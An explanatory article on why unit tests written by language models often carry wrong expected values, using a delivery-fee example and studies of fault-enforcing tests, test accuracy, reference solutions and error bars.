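# Oracle errors in unit tests written by language models

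## Test oracles and the two ways a model gets them wrong

A unit test is code that runs one part of a program, usually a single function, and checks the result. Language models that write unit tests make a characteristic mistake. They call the function correctly but compare its result with a value it should never return. If people use such a test to judge a program, or to train a model that writes programs, they will misjudge code because of the wrong value.

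A unit test consists of a test prefix, which sets things up and runs the code, and a test oracle, which checks whether the outcome is correct. *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?* (Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Java test whose prefix creates a signal of length 32,767 and shifts it by zero positions, and whose oracle asserts that the length is still 32,767. An oracle may also check that the code throws an exception, for instance on malformed input. Many tests have several assertions, and a single wrong expected value makes the whole test fail even if the other assertions are correct. In the paper's sample of programmer-written tests from 135 Java projects, 37.5% had four or more assertions.

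Take an online shop that needs a function `total(prices)`. The function returns the sum of the prices plus a delivery fee of 5, and the shop waives the fee when the sum is 50 or more. That description is the specification: an account, usually in natural language, of what the code should do. The implementation under test is the code that the test actually runs, which may be faulty. This one is:

```python
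def total(prices):
    s = sum(prices)
    if s > 50:          # should be >= 50
        return s
    return s + 5
```

For almost every basket the faulty version gives the right answer. It goes wrong only when the sum is exactly 50, so that a customer who buys goods at 20 and 30 pays 55. The following test catches the fault:

```python
def test_fee_waived_at_threshold():
    result = total([20, 30])    # test prefix
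    assert result == 50         # test oracle
```

A reference solution is a program that somebody trusts to meet the specification, in this case the same function with `>=` in place of `>`. It is used to check the tests, since a correct test should pass on it.

### The oracle problem

A programmer can derive the 50 in that assertion from the specification by adding 20 and 30 and noticing that the sum just reaches the threshold. Running the faulty function would give 55 instead.

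Software engineers call this the oracle problem, the difficulty of telling a program's correct behaviour on a given input from behaviour that may be incorrect. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys 694 publications on it, going back to 1978, when William Howden introduced the term "test oracle". It observes that researchers had spent nearly four decades automating the choice of test inputs, with considerable success, but that none of those advances helps to check the outputs.

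Their survey sorts the known remedies by where the oracle's information comes from. A specified oracle comes from a formal specification, which most projects do not have. A derived oracle comes from some other artefact, such as the documentation or an earlier version of the program. An implicit oracle needs no knowledge of the particular program, because it checks only for behaviour that is nearly always wrong, such as a crash. If none of these is adequate, a person has to decide whether the output is correct.

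The delivery fee example shows how little the low-effort remedies help with an ordinary logic fault. An implicit oracle misses the fault because 55 is a valid number. A metamorphic relation, a property that should hold across several runs of the same program, checks somewhat more. Barr and colleagues give the example of an exponential function, where the results for *a* and −*a* should multiply to 1. For the shop, the order of the prices should not change the total. This is also true of the faulty version, so the check passes. An oracle can find this fault only if it includes the "50 or more" rule.

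Those words are in natural language, and Barr and colleagues warn that documents written in it are often partial and ambiguous. The shop's specification doesn't make fully clear whether an empty basket costs 5 or nothing, so two careful programmers could write different oracles for `total([])` without either making a mistake.

The survey also gives a precise sense in which an oracle can be wrong. Write *D* for the oracle, a function that takes a record of what the tester did to the program and what the program did in response, and returns true if the behaviour is acceptable. (*D* may be partial, meaning that it gives no verdict on some records.) Write *G* for the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. Then, for every record *a*:

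- *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*), so that whatever the oracle accepts really is correct.
- *D* is complete if *G*(*a*) implies *D*(*a*), so that the oracle accepts everything that is correct.

In general, no practical oracle is both, and outside trivial cases nobody has access to *G*. A reference solution stands in for *G*, but it is useful only to the extent that people trust it.

### Regression oracles

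Test generators that predate language models mostly avoided the oracle problem. The best known for Java is EvoSuite (Fraser and Arcuri, 2011), which produces whole test suites with assertions. It uses a genetic algorithm to evolve a population of candidate test suites towards higher branch coverage, the share of the program's either-or decision outcomes that the tests exercise. When it reaches full coverage or runs out of time, it shrinks the best suite and adds assertions, taking the expected values from what the class does when the tests run. To choose which values to check, EvoSuite makes mutants, copies of the program with one small deliberate fault each, and keeps a small set of assertions that can distinguish the mutants from the original.

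Nothing in this procedure refers to what the program is for. The tool's creators acknowledge this in *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2015), writing that the assertions reflect observed rather than intended behaviour and that the tester must correct them wherever the code is faulty. In the paper's two controlled experiments, 97 people wrote tests for Java classes with planted faults, some working by hand and some with EvoSuite's help. EvoSuite increased code coverage by up to 300%, but people did not find measurably more bugs with it. The tool generated the inputs but left the oracle to the participants, who seem to have spent most of their time working out what the generated tests did.

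Randoop (2024), another generator for Java, builds its tests by random search. It picks a method, supplies arguments from values that earlier tests have computed, runs the resulting sequence of calls, and classifies the test by what happened. Tests that break a general contract of the language, such as the rule that every object must equal itself, go into a file of error-revealing tests. The other tests it keeps go into a file of regression tests, whose assertions record whatever value or exception came back. The manual's example creates an empty set, checks whether it contains the number 100, and records the result, `false`. By default Randoop also treats any exception as correct behaviour, because the method may have a precondition that Randoop was not given. For instance, a binary search may reasonably fail on an unsorted list.

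Randoop's contract checks are real oracles because they don't depend on what the code currently does, but they are very general. Given a Java version of the faulty `total` and the basket [20, 30], Randoop would find no broken contract and would record 55 as the expected result.

An assertion of this kind is a regression oracle. It is useful if the code is right today, because it will fail when a later change breaks the code. Barr and colleagues write that regression testing rests on an "implicit assumption" that the previous version can serve as an oracle. When that assumption is false, the test passes for as long as the shop overcharges, and fails when somebody corrects `>` to `>=`. The developer then has to find out whether the correction broke something or the test was wrong all along. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis,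 2026) describes this extra work for projects that accept generated tests without checking them.

### Copying the code and miscalculating the answer

Language models offered a way around this because, unlike EvoSuite, they can use the phrase "50 or more". They can also draw on comments, the names of functions and variables, and similar code in their training data. So a model could in principle write down what the program should do even when the program does something else. Whether it does so depends a good deal on its input.

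Suppose the model has the faulty implementation in its context, an arrangement known as code-visible generation. It picks the basket [20, 30], follows the code, finds that 50 is not greater than 50, adds the fee, and writes:

```python
assert total([20, 30]) == 55
```

The model has read the code correctly, but its oracle is wrong because the right answer is 50. It has produced a regression oracle, as EvoSuite would, but by reading the program instead of running it. Charoosaei and colleagues call such a test fault-enforcing, since it passes on the faulty code and fails on the corrected code. There is evidence that models generally tend to follow the code in this way. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested four models on code from 24 Java repositories and concluded that the models were more likely to capture what a program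 did than what its developers intended.

Now take the code away and leave only the specification. This is specification-only generation, and there is no longer any faulty behaviour to copy. But the model must now work out the expected output by itself, without running anything. It chooses the basket [12, 18, 21], drops a ten while adding and gets 41, correctly applies the fee because 41 is below 50, and writes:

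```python
assert total([12, 18, 21]) == 46
```

The prices sum to 51 and the shop waives the fee, so the correct total is 51. This time the model understood the specification but made an arithmetic error, and the test expects the wrong total. The reference solution and the faulty implementation both return 51 for this basket and both fail, so the failure doesn't indicate whether the code is correct.

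An error is harder to notice when the model copies the expected value from faulty code than when it miscalculates the value, because the copied value makes the test pass and people rarely investigate passing tests. A miscalculated value usually matches the output of neither correct code nor faulty code, so the test fails and someone has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong.

Code and test can share an error even when the model writes the test without seeing the code. A model may misread "50 or more" as "more than 50", write the function with `>`, and then write a test that expects 55 for [20, 30]. If it wrote the test in a separate session, from the specification alone, the same misreading would still lead it to expect 55. The test would pass because the model misread the specification the same way both times, so the pass is not evidence that the function is correct.

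### False passes and false failures

These errors matter more now that test results also serve as training signals. Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. For code, the model writes several programs for each problem, a harness runs them against the problem's tests, and each program earns a reward either for passing every test or in proportion to the share it passes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, call learning from unit tests a standard recipe for improving language models at programming. This training needs tests for thousands of problems. Careful human work still gives the most accurate tests, according to Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, but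 it is too expensive at that scale, so developers have turned to models to write the tests as well. Any errors in the oracles then become errors in the reward.

The move from testing to training has also made the terms "false positive" and "false negative" ambiguous. Software testers are trying to detect faults, so they call an alarm a "positive." ASTQB's *Glossary of Software Testing Terms v3*, from the American board for software-testing qualifications, defines a false positive as a result that reports a defect where none exists. *GAssert* (2021), which presents a tool for improving assertions in Java programs, likewise uses the term for an assertion that fails when it should pass. In reinforcement learning, the aim is to detect correct programs, so a "positive" is a pass. Zhang and colleagues use "false positive" for faulty code that passes the tests and "false negative" for correct code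 that fails them.

A reader who sees that a method lowers the false positive rate may therefore not know whether it reduces false alarms or missed bugs. The ASTQB glossary lists the synonyms "false-pass result" and "false-fail result", which avoid this ambiguity by naming the verdict itself.

| What happens | Usual term in software testing | Usual term in reinforcement learning | Unambiguous term |
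|---|---|---|---|
| The tests accept or reward wrong code | false negative | false positive | false pass |
| The tests reject correct code or deny it reward | false positive | false negative | false failure |

In the oracle survey's terms, an unsound oracle produces false passes and an incomplete one produces false failures. A single assertion can do both. The test that expects 55 for [20, 30] gives the faulty function a false pass and the reference solution a false failure, so a training run that relied on it would reward the bug and penalise the fix. The test that expects 46 for [12, 18, 21] gives the reference solution a false failure. It also correctly rejects the faulty function, but for a reason unrelated to the fault.

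False passes can also occur when every expected value is correct. The assertion `total([10, 20]) == 35` matches the specification, but both versions of the function satisfy it because a basket worth 30 is well below the threshold. The false positives that Zhang and colleagues set out to reduce are largely of this kind, caused by test suites that cover too little. A high rate of false passes therefore does not by itself indicate bad oracles. Adding a basket worth exactly 50 would expose the delivery-fee bug, provided that the person or model adding it also gives 50 as the expected total.

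## How to check whether a generated test is right

Someone who has a reference solution and a program that they know to be faulty can check a generated test by running it on both. The reference solution shows whether the expected value is right, and the faulty program shows whether the test can distinguish that fault from correct code. Two programs with two possible outcomes each make four classes, which Charoosaei and colleagues defined for a study of faulty pull requests. Four tests of the delivery-fee function fall into the four classes as follows:

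| Test | Reference solution returns | Faulty program returns | Outcome on reference | Outcome on faulty program | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total([20, 30]) == 50` | 50 | 55 | pass | fail | fault-revealing |
| `total([20, 30]) == 55` | 50 | 55 | fail | pass | fault-enforcing |
| `total([10]) == 15` | 15 | 15 | pass | pass | weak |
| `total([12, 18, 21]) == 46` | 51 | 51 | fail | fail | invalid |

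A test's class depends partly on which faulty program the tester chose. Suppose the fault were that the function never charges the fee. Then `total([10]) == 15` would be fault-revealing, because the faulty program would return 10. The test that expects 55 for [20, 30] would become invalid, because both programs would return 50. The outcomes of all four tests on the reference solution would not change.

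### Test accuracy

Test accuracy is the share of generated tests that pass on the reference solution, so measuring it doesn't require a faulty program. Fault-revealing and weak tests both count as accurate, so the four tests above have an accuracy of 50%. A model can score high by using easy inputs. If it tested only baskets with a single cheap item, it could score 100% and never catch the bug at the threshold.

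Accuracy per task is stricter than accuracy per test, because a task counts as correct only if all of its tests are correct. Take 40 tasks with five tests each, where 20 of the 200 tests are wrong. Accuracy per test is 90%. If the 20 wrong tests all belong to four tasks, accuracy per task is also 90%, but if they are spread over 20 tasks, it falls to 50%. The stricter figure matters when a program must pass the whole suite to earn its reward, because one wrong assertion is enough to reject a correct program. In their survey *LLM-Based Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) treat the two figures as complementary for this reason. They also ask researchers to report how many tests the model attempted, how many ran and how many remained after filtering, because accuracy computed only on the remaining tests can hide many failures.

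### Triggering a fault and detecting it

A test can miss a fault because its input doesn't expose the fault or because its oracle is wrong. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measure these causes separately in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They say a test triggers a fault if the output it checks differs between the faulty program and the reference solution, regardless of the assertion's expected value. The test detects the fault if it also fails on the faulty program and passes on the reference solution. A fault that a test triggers but doesn't detect therefore points to a wrong assertion.

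The basket [20, 30] triggers the delivery-fee fault, and a test that uses it detects the fault if it expects 50 but not if it expects 55. A test that expects 45 would fail on both programs, so it is invalid, like the [12, 18, 21] test. Correcting 45 to 50 produces a fault-revealing test, whereas correcting the [12, 18, 21] test from 46 to 51 produces only a weak one, because that basket never triggers the fault. To tell the two invalid tests apart, the tester has to record what each program returned as well as whether the test passed.

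### Passing tests and covered lines

People who generate tests for new code usually have no reference solution, so they often check that the tests pass on the current code and measure how much of it the tests run. Neither shows that an expected value is right.

If the code is faulty, every test that passes on it is either fault-enforcing or weak, so a filter that keeps only passing tests would discard `total([20, 30]) == 50` and keep `total([20, 30]) == 55`. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, give an example from a real Java library. A method should treat two pieces of text as equal if they have the same characters, even if Java stores them as different types. The buggy version returned false when the types differed. A model given this version wrote a test asserting that "abc" in one type does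 not equal "abc" in the other. Given the corrected version and the same prompt, it asserted that they are equal, and each test passes on the version it was generated from.

Coverage is no better a guide, since a coverage tool records which lines ran and ignores the value that the assertion expects. Tests expecting 50, 55 or 1,000 for [20, 30] all have identical coverage. In the experiments by Konstantinou and Tambon's team, test suites that five models wrote from task descriptions ran 96% to 99% of the lines on average but detected only about 25% of the faults. (The faults were hard ones, because the researchers kept the least detectable faulty program for each task.)

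When the code is correct, coverage gives some indication of how well tests catch bugs. Zhao and colleagues had 11 models write over 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models saw the corrected methods, the models whose tests covered more branches also caught more of the bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across models. When they saw the buggy methods, the correlation was weak however the researchers calculated it. The mutation score, the share of mutants that a test suite detects, doesn't apply to buggy code, because mutation testing has to start from tests that pass on the original program, and that excludes the tests that expose its bug.

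### Problems with the reference solution

Errors in the reference solution cause tests to be misclassified. Suppose the shop's reference solution also had `>` where it should have `>=`. The correct test, which expects 50 for [20, 30], would fail and lower the measured accuracy, while the test expecting 55 would count as correct.

Oracle errors occur even in well-known benchmarks. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) audited a dataset of paired correct and buggy programs that other researchers had built largely from HumanEval and MBPP, two widely used collections of short Python problems. Of the programs labelled correct, 17 of the 164 from HumanEval and 8 of the 91 from MBPP failed the strongest public tests. Some of these failures were not caused by bugs in the programs. Among all the programs that the audit set aside, 8 had a written requirement that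 left the input or the answer open, and for 3 the stronger tests gave the wrong expected output. Later counterexamples exposed defects in 79 of the 424 programs that the audit had accepted as correct, although at least 22 of those failed only at a numeric limit.

An easy first precaution is to run each reference solution on its own tests. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) excluded 2 of 542 problems because their reference solutions failed their own hidden tests, and an audit for the benchmark *CodeAssay* (2026) found seven tasks with a similar contradiction. This check catches disagreements between a solution and its tests, but not mistakes they share.

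A correct reference solution can also reject a legitimate test, because it returns one answer where the specification allows several. The shop's specification doesn't define the price of an empty basket. The reference solution returns 5, so a test that expects 0 fails. In a similar case that Liang and colleagues describe, two records have the same sort key and the specification doesn't define their order, so a test that requires one order will reject some correct programs. They recommend running each test suite on several independently validated implementations and reporting the share of these it rejects, alongside the share of faulty programs it catches. For programming contests, *CodeContests+* (2025) uses a checker, a small program that decides whether an output is valid, instead of comparing each output with a single expected one. Checkers also help with decimal results, which may differ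 slightly because of rounding.

A related problem is that an expected value is neither right nor wrong when the input falls outside the stated constraints. The shop's reference solution returns −5 for `total([-10])`, but only by accident, since nobody specified how to handle negative prices. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (the 2023 paper that extended HumanEval with many more test inputs) writes the constraints into each function as assertions, such as `assert n > 0`, and discards any generated input that violates them. The shop's assertion would be `assert all(p >= 0 for p in prices)`.

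### Mutants that behave like the original

The faulty program can also make the results misleading, especially if it is a mutant. Suppose all prices are whole numbers and the mutation changes `s >= 50` to `s > 49`. The program still gives the same results for every permitted basket, which makes it what software engineers call an equivalent mutant. When a tester uses one as the faulty program, every correct test is classed as weak and every wrong one as invalid, so the test suite appears to miss a fault when there is none. Test accuracy is unaffected, because it uses only the reference solution.

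Equivalent mutants make up between 4% and 39% of all mutants, according to studies cited in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026). No algorithm can identify them in every case. But as *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) points out, a test that passes on the original and fails on a mutant proves that the two behave differently, so that mutant is not equivalent. Charoosaei and colleagues used this as a filter, keeping a mutant only if a model that saw both versions could write such a test within eight attempts. The filter also removes real faults that are merely hard to find, so the tests are then checked against an easier set of mutants.

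### Failures with other causes

A generated test may fail on the reference solution before its oracle has compared anything, for example because it does not compile or calls a method that does not exist. Counting these failures as wrong oracles can severely exaggerate the oracle error rate, as the figures in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) show. In that study, four models wrote tests for 895 complex Java functions under four prompting strategies, which produced 14,320 test files.

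| Outcome | Test files | Share of all files |
|---|---|---|
| Ran and passed | 10,329 | 72.1% |
| Did not compile | 1,437 | 10.0% |
| Placeholder instead of a test | 1,073 | 7.5% |
| Stopped on an uncaught exception | 707 | 4.9% |
| Wrong assertion | 623 | 4.4% |
| Timed out or failed in another way | 54 | 0.4% |
| Unclassified | 97 | 0.7% |

Almost 28% of the files were unusable, but only 4.4% had an assertion that conflicted with the reference. Among the files that ran far enough to pass or fail on an assertion, the rate was 5.7%. The other failures reflect problems with the models and tools more than with oracles. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, produced 58.6% of the unusable files. All the placeholders came from one test-generation tool, Panta, which sometimes produced a stub asserting that true is true. Such a stub passes on any program, so a tester who looked only at outcomes would have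 counted it as a weak test, which would have raised the measured accuracy.

The 4.4% has two limitations. Shi and colleagues took the existing code as the reference, and the models could read that code, so any bug that a test copied from it counted as correct. Exceptions and wrong oracles are also harder to separate than the table suggests. If a test passes an empty list and expects 0, but the function correctly throws an exception, the test stops on an uncaught exception even though the real mistake is that it expected the wrong behaviour. Some of the 707 files may therefore belong with the 623.

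A test can also pass buggy code because its assertions never run. In the dataset that Farrag audited, each MBPP test defined a function containing three assertions, but nothing called it. Every program that loaded therefore passed, including all 533 correct entries and 252 buggy ones. When Farrag called the functions, 507 of the correct entries passed and none of the buggy ones did. A tester can guard against this by first running the test on a program that should certainly fail and checking that it does.

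### Sampling error

Suppose a tester runs 200 generated tests on reference solutions, and finds that 20 have wrong assertions. The measured error rate *p* is 10%. If the tests are independent of each other, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.1 × 0.9/200) ≈ 0.021

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4 percentage points, to either side, so the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 14%. With samples of this size, a model with an 8% error rate is not clearly better than one with a 12% error rate. Halving the margin to 2 points would take about 800 tests.

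But tests of the same task are seldom independent. A model that misreads "50 or more" will probably get every test at the threshold wrong. A standard correction from survey statistics, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language-model benchmarks, multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + ρ(*m* − 1). Here *m* is the average number of tests per task and ρ is the correlation between errors within a task, from 0 for no correlation to 1 for tasks whose tests are all right or all wrong. With 40 tasks of five tests each and ρ at 0.3, the design effect is 2.2 and the margin of error grows from 4.2 to 6.2 points. With ρ at 1, the margin is 9.3 points, the same as if the tester had checked only 40 tests.

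In practice nobody knows ρ in advance. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that works directly from the results:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*) )

Each *s* is 1 for a correct test and 0 for a wrong one, *s̄* is their average, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different tests from the same task. Each pair of wrong tests adds a large positive term. If the 20 wrong tests make up all the tests for four tasks, the sum is 72 and the standard error rises from 0.021 to 0.047, which again gives a margin of 9.3 points.

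The effect can be much larger in real data. Charoosaei and colleagues classed 16.9% of 3,483 tests for the SciPy library as fault-enforcing. Treating those tests as independent would give a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. The researchers instead resampled whole pull requests and got a 95% interval of 8.4% to 26.2%, which is about seven times as wide.

These formulas are approximations that are less reliable with little data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using intervals based on the normal distribution, like the ones above, for fewer than a few hundred items. Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 clusters, so the 9.3 points for 40 tasks may be too low. A tester who can check only 200 tests will usually get a narrower interval by taking one from each of 200 tasks, but then cannot measure accuracy per task.

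## What happens when the model sees the code it is testing

Test generators typically put the code to be tested in the prompt. The model may have just written that code itself, a setup that Konstantinou and colleagues examine in *On the risk of coding before testing*. If the code is faulty, the model has two conflicting accounts of what the program should do. In the shop example, they differ on a basket worth exactly 50.

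A model has good reasons to rely on the code. A description usually covers the main rule and a few special cases, whereas the code determines a result for every input, including those the description omits. Tracing code is also easier than deriving the intended result. For [20, 30], the model would have to identify that the sum equals the threshold and that the `>` in the code is a mistake.

That explanation is partly conjecture, but there is direct evidence that faulty code changes which tests a model prefers. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, took finished tests for Java methods and measured how probable a model found each one, first with the buggy method in the prompt and then with the fixed method. The score of a test *T* given code *C* is the average log probability of its tokens, the word fragments in which models read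 and write:

*S*(*T*, *C*) = (1/|*T*|) × Σ log *P*(*t*ᵢ | *C*, *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁)

When DeepSeek-V3 scored the tests, fault-enforcing tests had an average log-probability per token of −1.21 beside the buggy code and −1.31 beside the fixed code. Fault-revealing tests showed the opposite change, from −1.30 to −1.23. Two other models showed the same pattern. Over a 50-token test, a gap of 0.10 per token adds up to 5, which (with natural logarithms) makes a fault-enforcing test about 150 times as probable beside the buggy code. The text of the test was identical both times, so the change must come from the code.

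### Five prompts for the same problem

*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the tests that models write when shown correct code, faulty code or no code. The researchers had 11 models write tests for 470 Python problems from the HumanEval, MBPP and APPS collections. Each model received five prompts per problem: the description alone, a correct program alone, a faulty program alone, and the description with each program. For each problem, the researchers picked the faulty program at random from wrong solutions that models had written, and showed the same one to every model.

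These are simple averages over the three collections:

| What the model saw | Test accuracy | Accuracy per task | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 72.4% | 48.4% | 40.6% |
| Description and correct code | 73.9% | 44.9% | 47.4% |
| Description and faulty code | 47.1% | 27.4% | 38.1% |
| Correct code only | 62.3% | 34.1% | 35.5% |
| Faulty code only | 47.0% | 27.5% | 23.3% |

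The last column counts only detections by correct tests, on a separate set of wrong programs.

Adding correct code to the description raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, while adding faulty code lowered it by 25. The description alone scored highest on the stricter per-task measure. When the prompt contained faulty code, including the description made almost no difference to accuracy (47.1% with it, 47.0% without). Llama 3 has identical entries for those two prompts throughout, which may be a clerical error, but the result is similar for the other ten models (49.2% with the description, 49.0% without).

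Adding the description raised fault detection from 23.3% to 38.1% when the code was faulty. Among GPT-4's wrong tests on HumanEval, 48.6% had an unsuitable input when the model saw only the faulty code, compared with 2.1% when it also saw the description. Nearly all the rest of the wrong tests written with the description had a wrong oracle. This suggests that the description helped the model choose suitable inputs but didn't stop it from treating the code's outputs as correct.

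Test suites written from the description and a faulty program still caught the fault in that program 63% of the time, compared with 69% for suites written from the description alone and 78% for suites written from the description and correct code. A suite contains several tests, and it needs only one correct test on the right input to catch the fault.

It is harder to say how much of the lost accuracy comes from copying. Huang and colleagues found that 34.8% of tests written from the faulty program passed on that program, compared with 26.3% of tests written from the correct one. They read such passes as a sign that the code had misled the model, but Zhao and colleagues object that weak tests pass too. In their own data, almost 94% of the tests that passed on buggy code also passed on the fixed code. In Huang's data, 47.0% of the tests written from faulty code alone passed on the reference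 solution and 34.8% passed on the faulty program, so at least 18% failed on both. Those tests are invalid but don't match the faulty program's behavior, so a good part of the lost accuracy came from some other kind of confusion.

Models were less sensitive to their own mistakes than to other models'. The accuracy gap between correct and faulty code averaged 17.1 points for code from elsewhere and 8.5 points for code the model had written itself. However, results varied so much that for some models the gap had the opposite sign.

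All 11 models date from 2023 and 2024, and four of the open ones have only about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers dropped every problem that all the models had solved, because the experiment with faulty code needed a wrong solution. The remaining problems are harder, and the models probably write worse tests for them too.

The selection was much more severe for real repositories. Huang and colleagues started with 993 tasks from two collections of real Python bugs, BugsInPy and SWE-bench. For most of these, the models wrote no correct test from either version of the code, so the comparison uses only the 41 tasks with at least one correct test. On those tasks, with no descriptions given, test accuracy was 23.9% from correct code and 17.5% from buggy code. The paper's abstract reports a 47% fall in bug detection per task, from 13.5% to 7.1%. Counted per test, detection fell by about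 12%, from 35.3% to 31.0%. Five of the 11 models showed no per-task difference, and two accounted for most of the average gap. The effect was in the same direction as in the exercises, but these results give little indication of its size.

### The same assertion beside two versions of the code

When a model writes a whole test, faulty code can affect the choice of input as well as the expected value. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou and colleagues had models judge finished assertions instead, so the code could not affect the choice of input. Each prompt contained a Java method (the original or a mutant), a test prefix and one assertion, and the model answered in one word whether the assertion was correct. In the shop example, one prompt would pair `total([20, 30]) == 50` with the function that uses `>=`, and another would pair it with the function that uses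 `>`. The assertion is correct in both cases, so a model that judged by intended behaviour would accept it both times.

The table gives the share of correct assertions that each model accepted when the prompt also included the documentation and the whole class:

| Model | Beside correct code | Beside mutated code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 46.6% |
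| Codestral | 80.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.5% | 65.4% |

Every model accepted fewer correct assertions when it saw the mutant than when it saw the correct code. The low figures in the first column are partly due to the models' strictness. When the researchers asked for reasons, a model often replied that an assertion was true but too vague to be a useful check. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model that the researchers added later, was by far the best judge when it saw the correct code, but it also had the largest drop, 27 points.

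In one case, a model rejected the correct value, explaining that the method "is expected to return -2". Konstantinou and colleagues traced that expectation to the implementation the model had been shown. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of how it reached an answer, but this one fits the acceptance rates. Telling GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy did not change the pattern, and neither did having it summarise the method first.

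The experiment measures only how well models judge assertions they are given. When the models wrote assertions themselves, the code was always correct, so the study didn't measure how often they would write one that enforces a fault. The researchers also didn't design the wrong assertions to match the mutants' outputs, so the models' high rejection rates for wrong assertions beside mutated code (96% for DeepSeek V3) don't show that a model would reject `total([20, 30]) == 55` beside the function that returns 55.

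Test and variable names also affect accuracy. A developer's test might be called `shouldThrowForExistingPath` and use a variable called `path`, which reveals much of the intended behaviour. Konstantinou and colleagues replaced such names with `test0` and `var0` in 1,000 developer-written test prefixes. With the whole class shown, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 58.2% when only the test names changed, and to 47.1% when the variable names changed as well. DeepSeek V3 lost 10 points, almost all from the variable names, and Codestral lost 4. This is a problem for tools that take test prefixes from EvoSuite and ask a model for the assertion, because EvoSuite uses names like `test0`. If the shop's `test_fee_waived_at_threshold` had such a name, the model would lose its best clue to the intended behaviour.

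### Newer models and larger projects

One might expect stronger models to notice the fault and ignore it. The 2026 measurements give little support for that.

As in their study of coverage, Zhao and colleagues showed 11 models the buggy and fixed versions of 318 Java methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs. Charoosaei and colleagues worked with pull requests to three large Python projects. They planted faults that the projects' own tests missed and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the changed lines. The last column below is the share of fault-enforcing tests among tests that pass on one version and fail on the other.

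| Study and code shown | Fault-enforcing | Fault-revealing | Enforcing, of those that tell the versions apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, fixed code | 0.5% | 8.5% | 5% |
| Zhao, buggy code | 3.8% | 3.0% | 56% |
| Charoosaei, SciPy | 16.9% | 2.6% | 87% |
| Charoosaei, Qiskit | 8.4% | 2.4% | 78% |
| Charoosaei, pandas | 16.9% | 4.8% | 78% |

The values in the first two columns are small because most tests never trigger the fault. Among tests that pass on one version and fail on the other, showing the model buggy code raised the share that pass only on the buggy version from about one in twenty to more than half. The model wrote more wrong assertions and fewer correct ones, and the share of tests that reveal the fault fell by almost two thirds.

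Zhao's comparison isolates the effect of seeing the code better than Charoosaei's, because only the code in the prompt changed. In Charoosaei's experiment, the model also had up to six turns to revise each test until it passed on the faulty code. That rule alone encourages fault-enforcing tests, and the results do not separate its effect from that of seeing the code. Some of the tests show a model following the code even when the code's behaviour is strange. One planted fault in SciPy inverted a check for a missing optimiser, so that the default call failed, and the model wrote a test requiring the default call to raise an error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an exception, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing ones.

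In Zhao's data, reasoning models wrote a larger share of fault-enforcing tests from buggy code than other models did (4.6% against 2.9%). The two groups may differ in other ways, but switching reasoning on within the same model also raised the share, from 3.6% to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 3.2% to 3.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models also wrote a smaller share of fault-revealing tests with reasoning on. Across models, those that wrote the most fault-revealing tests from fixed code also tended to write the most fault-enforcing tests from buggy code (correlation 0.90). This would make sense if both results depend on skill at working out what code does, which helps when the code is correct but misleads when it is faulty. Huang and colleagues had found no strong link between a model's programming ability and how easily faulty code misled it, but they used older models and a different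 measure.

Asking the models to look for bugs in the code and then write tests as if those bugs were fixed did not solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of fault-enforcing tests stayed at 3.9% as long as the code remained in the prompt.

### When the model overrules the code

Models sometimes write tests that contradict the code they are shown. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, a total of 22,374 variants of short public Java and Python programs. Some variants had a one-line change that altered their behaviour. The models wrote 119,163 tests for these changed programs without any description of the programs' purpose, and 23,977 of the tests failed on the program that the model had just read. Of those failing tests, 99% executed the changed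 part and passed on the original program.

In one example, a program counts the distinct strings in a list of *n*. The researchers changed its loop to read only the first *n* − 1. In a fresh session, without seeing the original program, GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and expected the answer 10, although the changed program prints 9.

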